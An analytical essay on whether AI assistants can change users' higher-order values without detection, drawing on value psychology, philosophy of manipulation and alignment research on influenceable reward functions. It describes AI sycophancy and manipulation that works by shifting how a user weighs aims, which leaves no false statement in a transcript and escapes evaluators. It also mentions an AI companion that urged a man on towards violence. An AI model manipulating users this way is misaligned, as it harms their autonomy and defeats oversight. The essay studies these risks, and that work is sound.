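# Can AI systems change people's higher-order values without anyone noticing?

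## What higher-order values are, and what it means to detect a change in them

People ask conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for facts, help with writing, and help with decisions about their own lives. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) suggested that people might come to use such systems when they make long-term plans or choose life goals. If they do, a conversation could affect both the decision at hand and the general aims by which a person judges that decision and many later ones.

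*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes a person who is offered a better-paid job in another city, but whose partner prefers the city where they live now. She asks an AI system what to consider. The system lists considerations on both sides and leaves the choice to her, but it may still spend more words on the career than on the relationship. Whether to take the job is a concrete choice, but it depends partly on how she weighs two abstract aims, personal advancement and loyalty to someone close. The conversation might change her answer without changing how she weighs these aims, for example by telling her something new about rents. It might also change the weights themselves, which could affect decisions unrelated to this job.

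### What a value is

The most widely used account of values in psychology is Shalom Schwartz's. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Holding across situations distinguishes a value from an attitude or a norm. For example, a low opinion of one employer is an attitude because it has a particular object, whereas wanting to succeed is a value because it applies at work, in exams and in tennis matches.

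According to Schwartz (2022), people seldom act on one value alone. Most actions serve some of their values at the expense of others, and the trade-off among these guides what they do. Schwartz adds that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of a value mainly when a choice sets it against another they cherish. The woman with the job offer faces such a choice, so she would be likely to notice her values, but she might not notice that their weights had changed.

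Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) start instead from the philosophy of choice. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, they take from Charles Taylor the idea that values are the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are merely instrumental. When someone picks a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend, whether it is open is an instrumental criterion, while its allowing some intimacy is a value because it concerns something the chooser wants to honour. They consider single words such as "freedom" or "authenticity" too vague to be informative. They also separate values from preferences, which depend on a person's current understanding of the options, and from goals, which are often strategies for pursuing a value. By this distinction, if the woman turns the job down after learning that the rent would use up the raise, her preference has changed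 but her values need not have.

Value priorities are the relative weights a person gives to different values, as she reports or shows them at a given time. Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's underlying hierarchy of values, which usually changes slowly over years, from the priorities active during a particular judgement, which respond to context. A claim that an AI system "changed someone's values" could refer to either, and each requires different evidence. A questionnaire straight after a conversation can detect a change in active priorities, while a change in the hierarchy would have to last and appear in unrelated situations. A short-lived change can still matter a good deal, for example if the person signs a contract that afternoon.

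### Three meanings of "higher-order"

From here on, "higher-order value" means a general aim by which a person judges more specific goals and choices. For example, career advancement is higher-order relative to getting a particular job, which is higher-order relative to rehearsing for the interview. The phrase has two other established uses, both of which appear in work on AI influence.

One meaning of "higher-order" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. According to course notes from Pomona College, his 1971 paper defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition goes further, because the person wants a certain desire to move her to act. Frankfurt illustrates the difference between the last two with a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' craving so he can understand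 it, but doesn't want to act on it. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that craving, so when he does act on it, he can say that a force other than his own moved him.

In Frankfurt's sense, a higher-order desire is a desire about another desire, however general or specific it is. A wish for success in life is very general, but it is first-order because its object is success. If the woman in the example wishes she cared less about success, that wish is second-order, even if it concerns only this one job. A conversation could therefore lead her to give more weight to advancement while she still disapproves of her ambition, or lead her to approve of ambition she already had.

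Frankfurt's distinction also bears on whether a change was bad. One candidate standard for separating good influence from bad is reflective endorsement, which is a person's approval of a value after considering both the value and how she came to hold it. The Pomona College notes raise a worry about any test of this kind. Frankfurt wants a person's will to conform to her second-order volitions, but it may matter how that conformity came about. If an influence changed both a value and her approval of it, she would still endorse the value she now held.

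The remaining use comes from Schwartz's theory, where "higher-order values" are four broad groups of narrower values. These groups are close to the sense used here because they are general aims, but they belong to a fixed classification. Loyalty to a partner, for example, is a higher-order value in the ordinary sense used here, whereas Schwartz would place it within one of the four groups.

### Schwartz's circle

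Schwartz arranges values around a circle according to whether people can pursue them together. Neighbouring values share a motivation, while distant values tend to conflict. Defying an authority, for example, expresses independence and serves a taste for excitement, but it goes against conformity. People still hold conflicting values, and they pursue them through different acts at different times.

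The original theory divided the circle of values into ten, and the 2012 revision divides the same circle into nineteen. Schwartz and colleagues regard the circle as a continuum, like a colour wheel, so researchers may divide it more finely or more coarsely to suit their purpose, and the four higher-order groups are a coarse division.

| Higher-order group | The values in it | Focus |
|---|---|---|
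| Openness to change | Self-direction in thought; self-direction in action; stimulation; hedonism (which borders on self-enhancement) | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, meaning success by social standards; power over people; power over resources; face, meaning one's public image (which borders on conservation) | Personal |
| Conservation | Personal security; societal security; tradition; conformity to rules; interpersonal conformity, meaning not upsetting others; humility (which borders on self-transcendence) | Social, except for personal security |
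| Self-transcendence | Dependability and caring towards one's own circle; concern for equality and justice; protection of nature; tolerance | Social |

Openness to change is opposite conservation on the circle, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. The circle also divides into a half with a personal focus, where values concern outcomes for oneself, and a half with a social focus, where they concern outcomes for other people or established institutions. The two halves conflict in the job offer, since achievement and power over resources are reasons to go, while caring and dependability are reasons to stay.

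Schwartz and colleagues split conservation between the two halves, with personal security on the personal side and societal security on the social side. Researchers who score whole groups of values lose that distinction. Rahman and colleagues, for instance, count all of conservation as social, so a participant who became more anxious about her own safety would be scored as having shifted towards the social side.

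Researchers commonly measure priorities with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire. It has 57 short descriptions of people's goals or wishes, three for each of nineteen values. Respondents rate how much each person described is like them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", and the researchers infer their values from the answers. The questionnaire measures some values more precisely than others. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) report that it measured fifteen of the nineteen reliably in the vast majority of the groups they studied.

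Some people rate every value highly and others rate every value low, so a researcher can learn little from their raw ratings about which values matter most to them. Schwartz therefore recommends subtracting each person's average rating from their individual scores. The resulting scores measure relative importance, so when one rises, others must fall. If a respondent rates ambition higher than before and her other ratings stay the same, her relative score for loyalty will drop even though she cares about her partner as much as she did. A report that a conversation "reduced" a value is therefore unclear unless it states whether the score is relative or absolute.

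### Persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

Persuasion here means any attempt, fair or unfair, to use communication to change what someone believes, wants or does. Philosophers often use a narrower term, rational persuasion, for influence that works by giving reasons. *Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) treats manipulation as a way of influencing behaviour that is distinct from both rational persuasion and coercion. Some influence fits none of these three categories. Someone who dresses well for a job interview, for example, neither argues nor threatens, and few people would call it manipulation.

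No definition of manipulation satisfies everyone. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, loosely describes it as a means of getting a person to do something she was not initially inclined to do. Good arguments do that too, so a definition must also specify what sort of means manipulation is. A common first answer is that it bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) tests that idea against guilt trips, nagging and emotional blackmail, none of which wholly bypasses the target's deliberation the way people imagine subliminal advertising does. Read strictly, the definition excludes most of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

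Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more precisely as "hidden influence". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes them, the target is not consciously aware of how someone is influencing her and could not easily become aware of it. They have in mind an influencer who exploits weaknesses in the target's decision-making. The definition fits framing effects and misdirection well, but it fits less well when an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh baking and the buyers know why, or when a subscription is deliberately exhausting to cancel. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, uses both cases against it. He also points out that many hidden influences on our decisions seem harmless, and that under this definition part of the burden shifts to victims, who could end manipulation by noticing it.

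Robert Noggle gives a more specific account, based instead on what the influencer is trying to do. He holds that a manipulator tries to make the target's beliefs, desires or emotions violate the standards that govern them. A scammer who writes as a relative in need of money wants the reader to believe something false. A flatterer might want someone to feel more pride than the facts support. Manipulation in this sense requires intent but not secrecy, and Klenk thinks the need for intent makes the account seriously difficult to apply to software. He gives the example of a firm that lets a program test several web page designs and automatically adopt whichever sells most. The chosen page may be full of tricks that nobody at the firm intended.

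Klenk defines manipulation by the influencer's indifference to revealing reasons. On his account, an influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the influencer did not choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the target. An "aim" can be a function, so a recommendation system can operate manipulatively when its suggestions serve to hold attention rather than to show people reasons. Purely accidental influence is not manipulation under this definition. Klenk concedes that he has yet to specify what revealing reasons amounts to, and that every generative AI system might count as a manipulator under his criterion.

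Of these three accounts, only the first makes hiddenness part of the definition of manipulation, and only the last clearly allows manipulation that nobody intended. The phrase "undetected manipulation" is therefore nearly redundant for Susser and his co-authors, while for Noggle and Klenk someone has to show in each case that the manipulation went undetected. An AI system that dwelt on the woman's career because such replies kept users talking would be a manipulator by Klenk's test, but by Noggle's only if some person or system meant to lead her astray.

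Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to affirm a user's views, plans or self-image more than the merits warrant. Ordinary persuasion pushes a person towards the persuader's preferred conclusion, whereas a sycophantic system has no preferred conclusion and follows the user's lead. If the woman says she is leaning towards the new job, the system praises her drive, but it would have praised her devotion had she leaned the other way. Either reply could strengthen the aim she already favoured, and neither contains any disagreement for her to notice. Sycophancy may count as manipulation on Klenk's account if the reply is better explained by its pleasing the user than by its showing her reasons.

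Experimenters have to separate the two kinds of influence. Rahman and colleagues started every conversation in their experiment with the same message, which asked for the main things to consider, so that the system would not begin by agreeing with a participant's initial leaning.

### Three questions inside "undetected"

A claim that an influence went undetected is clearer if it specifies what went unnoticed and by whom. Klenk raises a similar question about the hidden-influence account, asking whether the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or the way the influence came about must stay hidden from the target. For changes in values, a slightly different distinction is useful.

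The first question is whether the user notices that her priorities have changed. To notice, she has to compare how much each value matters to her now with how much it mattered before, which she probably never put into words. She can feel a conflict between advancement and loyalty without remembering how much each mattered to her last week.

Full user detection means that a person both notices the change and correctly attributes it to the AI system. A user may know that she has become more ambitious but put it down to turning thirty, or to having thought the matter through. She may also attribute to the system a change that would have happened anyway. A person can also recognise an attempt at influence without knowing whether it worked, as house buyers can with the baking trick.

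The third question is whether an outside evaluator can show that the AI system caused the change. Transcripts are the natural place to look, but even a complete transcript has limits. Klenk observes that a sentence such as "you promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation, and an evaluator can't tell which from the wording. Emphasis is even harder to judge, because a list with five points on each side can look balanced when all the longer and warmer sentences are on one side. A transcript also records only what the system and the user wrote, not what the user would otherwise have come to value.

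Measuring a person's values before and after a conversation can show a difference, but not that the AI system caused it. Thinking about a dilemma can by itself make certain values more prominent, and answering questions about one's values can shift later answers. The evaluator therefore needs a counterfactual baseline, which is an estimate of what the person would have valued or chosen without the AI system, or with a different one.

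No one can observe the same person both having and not having the same conversation. Experimenters get round this by assigning people at random to groups and letting one group stand in for the missing version of the other. They then subtract one change from the other:

estimated effect = (after − before, with the AI conversation) − (after − before, in the comparison group)

In a hypothetical study, people who talk to the system move 0.4 points towards personal focus, and the comparison group moves 0.3 points in the same direction. The conversation accounts for only 0.1 points, but an evaluator who measured only the first group would report 0.4. That evaluator would also miss the conversation's effect if the first group did not move while the comparison group drifted 0.3 points towards social focus.

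The meaning of a measured effect depends on what the comparison group did. Rahman and colleagues gave theirs a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations in each dilemma, with no chance to reply. Subtracting that group's result isolates what live conversation adds to reading AI text. The design cannot show how people would have judged with no AI at all, because any influence the text had on both groups cancels out. Comparing the AI conversation with a conversation with a friend, or with a differently trained system, would measure a different effect.

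Random assignment can also show only how much a system changed a group's values on average, not whose values it changed. The average can be zero even if some people shift towards ambition and others towards loyalty. The woman with the job offer had one conversation and then made one decision, so she has no comparison group. An evaluator could tell her what such conversations tend to do to people like her, but that wouldn't establish what this one did to her.

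## The argument from deliberation: why abstract aims are hard to check

No evaluator can tell the woman with the job offer how one conversation affected her, but she might find out for herself. If the AI system misled her about the new city, she would probably learn the truth by living there. But if it changed how much she cares about her career, she may never find out, because people check their choices against their general aims and have little to check those aims against.

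The argument below is a reconstruction, drawn mainly from two papers written for other purposes. One is about how machines could learn what people value, and the other is about what it means to lose control to AI systems. Philosophers have long disputed several of the argument's premises.

### The argument in five steps

1. People test an option by asking whether it serves their more general aims.
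2. The more general an aim is, the fewer aims stand above it by which a person could test it.
3. The results that bear on a general aim come late and have many causes.
4. Once an aim has changed, the person judges by the changed aim.
5. An influence on a general aim therefore leaves fewer signs than an influence on a concrete choice.

Step 1 rests on the idea that values explain one another, which comes from *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025). In the paper's example, Miriam gets a flu shot because she values being vaccinated, and she values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. The same structure lets us predict wishes that a person has never shown. Most of us could guess that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because we assume he cares about his health and a scorpion threatens it.

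De Font-Reaulx puts this into a formula. The value V(o) that a person places on an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o), meaning its value apart from anything it leads to, plus its impact on each further outcome x that she cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

His simplest version of the impact term reduces to a product:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x given o) − P(x given not o)]

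The first bracket is how much x matters to her. The second is how much she thinks o changes the probability of x. Suppose Miriam considers having the flu 10 units worse than not having it and believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 units to her. If she learns that she is already immune, the difference in probability falls to zero, and so does the value of the vaccine to her. Evidence about the world can correct her probability estimates. But to question how much the flu matters, she has to ask what is bad about having it, which means considering a more general aim, such as health.

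Step 2 of the argument is that such questions soon run out. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of a man who exercises to keep his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but who can give no further reason for hating pain. Hume calls avoiding pain an ultimate end. At that point only r(o) is left in the formula, and it contains no belief that evidence could correct. De Font-Reaulx also describes a person who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. Learning the facts would remove his reason for valuing it. The facts would also give someone who simply loves smoking a reason to stop, but they wouldn't show that he was mistaken to enjoy it.

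*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for the claim that results come late. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and it ranks goals and decisions by generality. Operational decisions are procedural, and people can often tell quickly that one was wrong. Strategic decisions are abstract and long-term, and people find it very hard to recognise a mistake, both when they make it and for a long time afterwards. Ideals rank above both and explain why a person has her other high-level goals.

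Within a month of moving, the woman can check what the system told her about rents. Finding out whether she was right to put her career first could take ten years, and the evidence would still be ambiguous. If she is lonely by then, the cause could be the move, the hours she works, or a relationship that was already cooling when she left.

Chin and colleagues also come close to step 4. They write that people who spend long periods with recommender systems and AI-generated content may drift away from their higher-order values without fully noticing, because the drift feels to them like a shift in "seemingly authentic preference". In support, they cite research in which prolonged exposure to information shifted people's views whether or not the information was valid, and the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who approached the British Queen's residence with a crossbow in 2021 after an AI companion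 had urged him on. In neither case did anyone measure whether people noticed a change in what they wanted, so the claim about how drift feels is a plausible conjecture.

Their claim also concerns a slightly different situation, in which a person's lower goals drift while the higher-order values stay the same. Someone who becomes radicalised, for instance, may still want a fair and peaceful society but pursue it in ways that no longer serve it. That person could in principle notice the mismatch. Chin and colleagues recommend that people write down their goals before they use AI extensively and then review them regularly without AI input. But if a higher-order value has changed, a person reviewing their goals may find no mismatch, because they compare those goals with the value as it is now. They could detect the change only by looking at what they wrote down earlier.

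Step 5 follows if people detect influence mainly by finding that something falls short of a standard they still hold. In an informal comment, k polym, a user of the forum LessWrong, suggests a related point. Manipulation is easier to distinguish from honest counsel if we treat a person's preferences as constant, because we can then ask whether the AI is truthful about what it expects to happen.

### The job case in numbers

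Suppose the woman scores each option from 0 to 10 for advancement and for closeness to her partner. Leaving scores 8 for advancement and 3 for closeness, while staying scores 4 and 8. She gives advancement a weight of 0.4 and closeness a weight of 0.6, so:

leaving = (0.4 × 8) + (0.6 × 3) = 5.0

staying = (0.4 × 4) + (0.6 × 8) = 6.4

Without any influence, she stays. An AI system could get her to leave by falsely claiming that the couple would remain nearly as close as before, so that she scores closeness at 7 instead of 3. That raises her total score for leaving to 7.4. She moves and finds that closeness is 3, so her life scores 5.0 by her own weights. This is 2.4 less than she expected, and she can trace the shortfall to a particular false claim.

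The system could also dwell on her career until the weights become 0.6 for advancement and 0.4 for closeness. Leaving then scores 6.0 and staying 5.6, although nobody has told her anything false. She moves, and the scores turn out to be 8 for advancement and 3 for closeness, as she expected. Her new weights again give a total of 6.0, so she sees no shortfall.

| What the system does | Leaving, as she expects it | Staying, as she expects it | Leaving, as she later judges it | Shortfall |
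|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 | 6.4 | She stays | None |
| Overstates closeness after leaving (7, not 3) | 7.4 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Shifts the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 | None |
| Understates closeness if she stays (5, not 8) | 5.0 | 4.6 | 5.0 | None |

Whether the system lied about leaving or shifted her weights, she ends up with 5.0 by her original weights when she could have had 6.4. By the new weights, the move gained her 0.4. To judge whether the conversation harmed her, an evaluator must therefore choose between the old values and the new ones, which is a separate problem.

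A smaller lie would not help the system avoid detection. Staying leads by 1.4 at the start, so a false claim about leaving can reverse her decision only if it overstates leaving's total by more than 1.4, and she will later discover that shortfall. Changing her weights creates no shortfall, however large the change, and it reverses her decision once the weight on advancement passes 5/9, or about 0.56.

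*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports experiments that separate these two routes. In one experiment, the researchers assigned values to the targets of persuasion, so success depended on what information the persuaders disclosed. In another, the targets kept their real values, which the researchers inferred from a survey, and a persuader could also succeed by changing those values. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the target chose the persuader's preferred proposal. That is a suitable measure of how often persuasion works, but the choice alone doesn't show which route led to it.

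De Font-Reaulx gives another example of this difficulty. Ben takes a can of anchovies from the shelf, either because he wants anchovies or because he wants tuna and has misread the label. An observer who knows that Ben hates anchovies can infer that he made a mistake. Similarly, someone who sees the woman accept the job would need to know how she weighed her career against her partner before the conversation.

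The last row of the table counts against the argument. The system tells her that closeness would drop to 5 even if she stayed, perhaps because her partner would resent her for giving up the job. This lowers her estimate of staying to 4.6, so she leaves, and her new life is worth the 5.0 she expected. She has believed a falsehood about a concrete matter, but she never finds out because she doesn't live the life it described. Influence on a concrete choice can therefore also leave no shortfall, if it works by making the option she rejects look worse than it is.

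The two cases still differ because facts contradict the false claim, even if nobody looks them up. She could ask her partner whether he would resent her, and a friend who read the transcript might doubt the prediction. When the system only changes how much weight she gives each consideration, the transcript may contain no false statement for the friend to find.

### Whether people deliberate about ends

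Aristotle's account of deliberation supports the first two steps. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he writes that we deliberate about how to reach our ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade, because each takes the end as given and looks for a way to reach it. If all deliberation worked like this, the woman could think hard about how to advance without ever asking whether advancement deserves the weight she gives it.

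Aristotle thought that people get the right ends through virtue of character, which they acquire by habit. If so, an AI system that someone talks to every day might affect their ends much as friends and upbringing do, without ever giving them an argument to examine.

Scholars disagree about how much his remark rules out. The Greek phrase often translated as "means" is closer to "the things towards the end", and in the 1970s the philosopher David Wiggins argued that these include whatever would count as achieving the end. On that reading, someone who wants to be a loyal partner can deliberate about whether loyalty requires living in the same city.

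Aurel Kolnai rejected the doctrine more directly in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). He thought that finding an efficient means to a settled end was closer to calculation, and that people deliberate in the full sense when their ends compete. The job offer fits his description. Neither advancement nor closeness is a means to the other, and an aim general enough to cover both, such as living well, is too vague to rank them. The woman can't settle the question by consulting a higher aim, yet people in her position do deliberate, sometimes for weeks.

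Henry Richardson argues in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) that people can reason about an end by making it more specific and seeing how well the result fits with their other ends. The woman might decide that closeness, for the two of them, means being at home while her partner looks after his sick mother. Closeness in that sense rules out leaving this year, but not necessarily later, so she might ask the employer to wait. She has revised her idea of closeness by considering it alongside her other aims, without needing a higher one.

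If Kolnai and Richardson are right, step 1 describes only part of deliberation. Step 2 may still be true, since a more general aim has fewer aims above it, but that doesn't mean a general aim goes unchecked. Even with her weights at 0.6 and 0.4, the woman cares about closeness, and she can notice that her plans leave little room for it.

Richardson's account also suggests a kind of influence that the numbers don't capture. Suppose the system proposes that real loyalty means supporting each other's growth, wherever that takes each of them. She may accept this and still sincerely say that loyalty matters more to her than success. The weight she gives each value hasn't changed, and the system has made no false prediction, but loyalty no longer gives her a reason to stay. A questionnaire that measured only how important loyalty is to her might therefore show no change. This is a practical reason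 to share Klingefjord and colleagues' worry that single words are too vague to identify a value.

### Learning from experience what matters

John Dewey objected to the idea that people first fix their ends and only then look for means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he discusses a story by Charles Lamb in which a house accidentally burns down with pigs inside, and the owners find that they like the taste of roast pork. They then build houses and burn them down whenever they want more. Dewey points out that this practice is absurd only if we judge the end together with what people must sacrifice to reach it. People learn what their ends are worth partly by finding out what they have to do, and give up, to achieve them.

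The woman could learn in this way too. She predicted correctly that closeness would fall to 3, so her evenings alone don't surprise her. She may still discover that they matter more than she thought, and conclude that she overrated her career. Her experience would then have given her a reason to change the weights, even though none of her predictions failed.

Elijah Millgram develops a similar view in *Practical Induction* (1997). He thinks people can generalise from pleasure and displeasure, which he treats as something like observations of what is worth wanting. Someone who has found three promotions in a row dull has some evidence that a fourth won't satisfy her. If Millgram is right, Hume's chain of reasons doesn't have to stop at an end that nothing can correct, because experience can directly provide evidence for or against the end itself.

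De Font-Reaulx has since moved towards this position. His 2025 paper treats the intrinsic value r(o) as given. In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, he defends what he calls externalism, the view that a rational agent treats an option's value much like its weight, as a quantity that doesn't depend on her preferences and that she can estimate from evidence. Reward signals in the brain are one important source of that evidence. He also suggests that evolution has plausibly tuned our minds to read these signals in ways that steer us towards what is good for us. On this view, a conversation that made the woman overrate advancement would have given her a wrong estimate, which later experience could correct. Someone who thinks that a person's desires determine what is valuable for her would reject that description, but could still agree with Millgram that she can learn something about her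 desires from her feelings after the move.

The job case shows how this objection limits step 4. Suppose the conversation changed the weights she states and acts on to 0.6 and 0.4, but her satisfaction with her life still depends on the old weights of 0.4 and 0.6. She expects the move to be worth 6.0, but it feels like 5.0, so there is now a shortfall of 1.0. If her satisfaction has also come to depend on the new weights, there is no shortfall. Step 4 therefore holds only when an influence also changes the feelings she would otherwise use to correct her judgement. Whether AI conversations do that is an empirical question, and asking people to rate their values would not settle it.

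A shortfall of 1.0 would also be harder to interpret than the 2.4 that followed the lie. After the lie, she can compare the claim that closeness would be 7 with the 3 she has. After the change of weights, she knows only that a life with the features she expected is less satisfying than she expected. She might blame the new city or her manager, or decide that the first year is always hard, and the later she notices the feeling, the more such explanations there will be.

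She might also take the feeling back to the AI system. In a co-written chapter, de Font-Reaulx, Alejandro Botas and Luke Hewitt argue that sycophantic systems give users inaccurate evidence, which makes both their beliefs and their values worse. If she says that she is lonely and the system replies that loneliness is a necessary part of growth, it has reinterpreted the experience that might have corrected her. The chapter also presents a measure of how sycophantic different models are, which revealed substantial differences between them. Because it measures only the models' behaviour, it can't show how much users' values change in response.

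Ordinary forgetting could help her instead. If the change in her weights was short-lived, as some experiments suggest such changes are, her old weights return and she rates the move at 5.0. She notices the loss without learning anything new, though possibly after she has given up her flat.

### Specific verdicts against general aims

In reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people adjust their general principles and their verdicts on particular cases until the two agree. Nelson Goodman had earlier described the same process in logic, where we give up a rule if it allows an inference we refuse to accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. Since both principles and verdicts are open to revision, people can correct a general aim in light of a verdict on a particular case.

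The woman has plenty of verdicts to use. Suppose that last year she turned down a weekend project to stay at home with her partner, and she is still glad she did. The project would have scored 7 for advancement and 4 for closeness, and staying at home scored 4 and 7. Under her old weights, staying at home scores higher overall, by 5.8 to 5.2. The new weights reverse those totals, which implies that she chose wrongly. If she feels sure that she chose well, she has a reason to distrust the new weights.

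The most serious difficulty for step 2 is that a general aim, though it has few aims above it, bears on many more particular decisions than a specific goal does. The goal of getting this one job is relevant to a handful of choices, while the weight she gives to closeness affects hundreds. In any of those, a changed weight could produce a verdict she can't accept. The argument also has to assume that people test aims only against more general aims, and reflective equilibrium gives good reason to think this is false.

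But the method doesn't guarantee that she will notice anything. When a principle and a verdict conflict, she may revise either one, so she could keep her new weights and decide that she was too timid last year. If the system helps her review her past decisions, it may encourage her to reinterpret each one in the same way, until her verdicts agree with her new weights. She would then have reached an equilibrium, and might not sense that anything had gone wrong.

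Rawls set aside judgements that people make without confidence, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The woman could similarly rely only on judgements that she reached, and preferably wrote down, before she discussed her life with an AI system. The system can't have influenced those judgements, so they give her a fairly independent check. But if she now disagrees with them, they don't show whether she has been misled or has learned something.

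Most people don't carry out this exercise. Schwartz observes that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and someone who never puts her aims into words won't compare them with last year's choices. A reflective person with time and a good memory can use the checks that Richardson and Rawls describe. People can therefore detect a changed aim, but it doesn't follow that they usually do.

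Other people can help with the comparison. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt use organised discussion among citizens as a standard for judging how AI conversations influence opinion. But they apply it to specific proposals, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $20 an hour. To apply a similar standard to the woman's case, we would need to know how good discussion changes the weight people give to career and partnership, and people agree much less about what a good change would be.

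### Whether stability makes up for poor checks

The objections narrow the conclusion in step 5. If an AI system changes someone's general aims, and her feelings change with them, the outcome of her decision won't reveal the influence. She may find signs of it in her past verdicts, her other aims or an old diary, but only if she looks for them. The outcome is more likely to reveal a false claim about the option she takes.

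This would matter little if general aims hardly ever moved. Rahman and colleagues, for instance, describe a person's underlying hierarchy of values as changing slowly over years. An undetected change requires both that the influence succeeds and that nobody notices, so the relevant quantity is a product:

chance of an undetected change = chance of a change × chance that nobody detects it

Suppose an AI system changes a specific belief in 30% of conversations, and people later detect 70% of those changes. Undetected changes then occur in 9% of conversations. If the system changes a general aim in 5% of conversations and people detect only a tenth of those changes, the figure is 4.5%. In this invented example, aims undergo fewer undetected changes than beliefs because they are more stable, even though people detect a smaller share of the changes. If the system changed aims in 15% of conversations,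 the figure would be 13.5%, which is higher than for beliefs. The deliberative argument supports only a guess about the detection rate, so by itself it can't show that abstract aims are more at risk than concrete choices.

If a person's aims are stable because they fit with hundreds of her judgements and habits, the connections that make an aim hard to change also make it checkable. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, lowering the value of closeness also lowers the value of everything she wants for its sake, such as living near her family or keeping Sundays free. She would have to stop caring about many familiar things, and she might well notice.

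But aims may also be stable because nothing has disturbed them. Someone who sees the same friends and does the same work for twenty years gets little encouragement to rank her values differently. That her values were stable over those years is weak evidence that they would stay the same if she talked every day with a system that responds to everything she tells it.

Gradual change is a particular worry because a questionnaire before and after any one conversation would probably miss it. Suppose the weight she puts on advancement rises by 0.01 per conversation, from 0.40 to 0.60 over twenty conversations. The sixteenth takes it past 5/9 and reverses her decision, though it changes the weight no more than the others do. This example assumes that the changes add up. If each one fades before the next conversation, she never reaches the threshold.

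A changed aim also affects more decisions than a false belief about one city, but a shift from 0.4 to 0.6 reverses only those that were already fairly evenly balanced. If staying had scored 10 for closeness instead of 8, the woman would have stayed even with her new weights, by 6.4 to 6.0. The damage from an undetected shift therefore depends on how often she faces decisions where career and closeness conflict and the options score nearly the same.

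Stability can also work against her once a change has taken hold. If the new weights become as firm as the old ones were, her partner's objections will have little effect on them. She may even think the objections are wrong because her values have never changed easily.

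## What standard could an evaluator use?

An evaluator might run a well-designed experiment and find that conversations with an AI system moved people, on average, towards career and away from family. She would know that the system had changed their priorities, but not whether it had manipulated them. A frank talk with a sister, or a year looking after a sick parent, can shift the same priorities just as much, and few people would call that manipulation. She needs a standard for judging the change, and most available standards concern beliefs and decisions.

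### Old values or new ones

If an evaluator uses the most obvious standard, the person's own approval, the verdict can depend on whether she judges by her old values or her new ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that acts in steps. At each step the world is in a state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the result. The usual model has one reward function that never changes, so the best way to act is the one with the highest expected total reward.

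Carroll and colleagues make the score, R_θ(s, a, s′), depend on the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates events. The same event can therefore score well under one θ and badly under another, and the system's actions can change θ. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best according to every θ the person could reach.

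In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, but a single exposure would turn him into someone who does. He scores the first exposure at −100, and once converted he scores each further one at 100. With doing nothing set at zero, three exposures give these totals:

| Whose evaluation counts | Total for three exposures | What the system should do |
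|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | Nothing |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Show him the theories |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | Show him the theories |

Most people would side with Bob as he was. But if the system instead offered piano lessons that Bob dreaded and would come to love, the numbers could be the same, and many people would side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues point out that retelling an example without changing its mathematics can change our intuitions about it. An evaluator therefore has to know what the new aims are and how the person came to hold them, as well as the before-and-after scores.

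Judging a change by a person's old values can mean endorsing a life he now hates. Carroll and colleagues test this standard on a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he will hate living as one. By his old values, the assistant should push him into that life and keep him there, even though by then he scores every step at −10 and no longer has the ambition that justified it. Old values can also be bad for the person who holds them. A therapy chatbot that served only the preferences a user had on the first day might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that he would later have questioned.

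The "old" values may already be a product of AI influence. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the measurements start, the same standard favours keeping him a conspiracy theorist, a problem Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. An evaluator would face this problem if her baseline came from people who had already talked to chatbots daily for two years.

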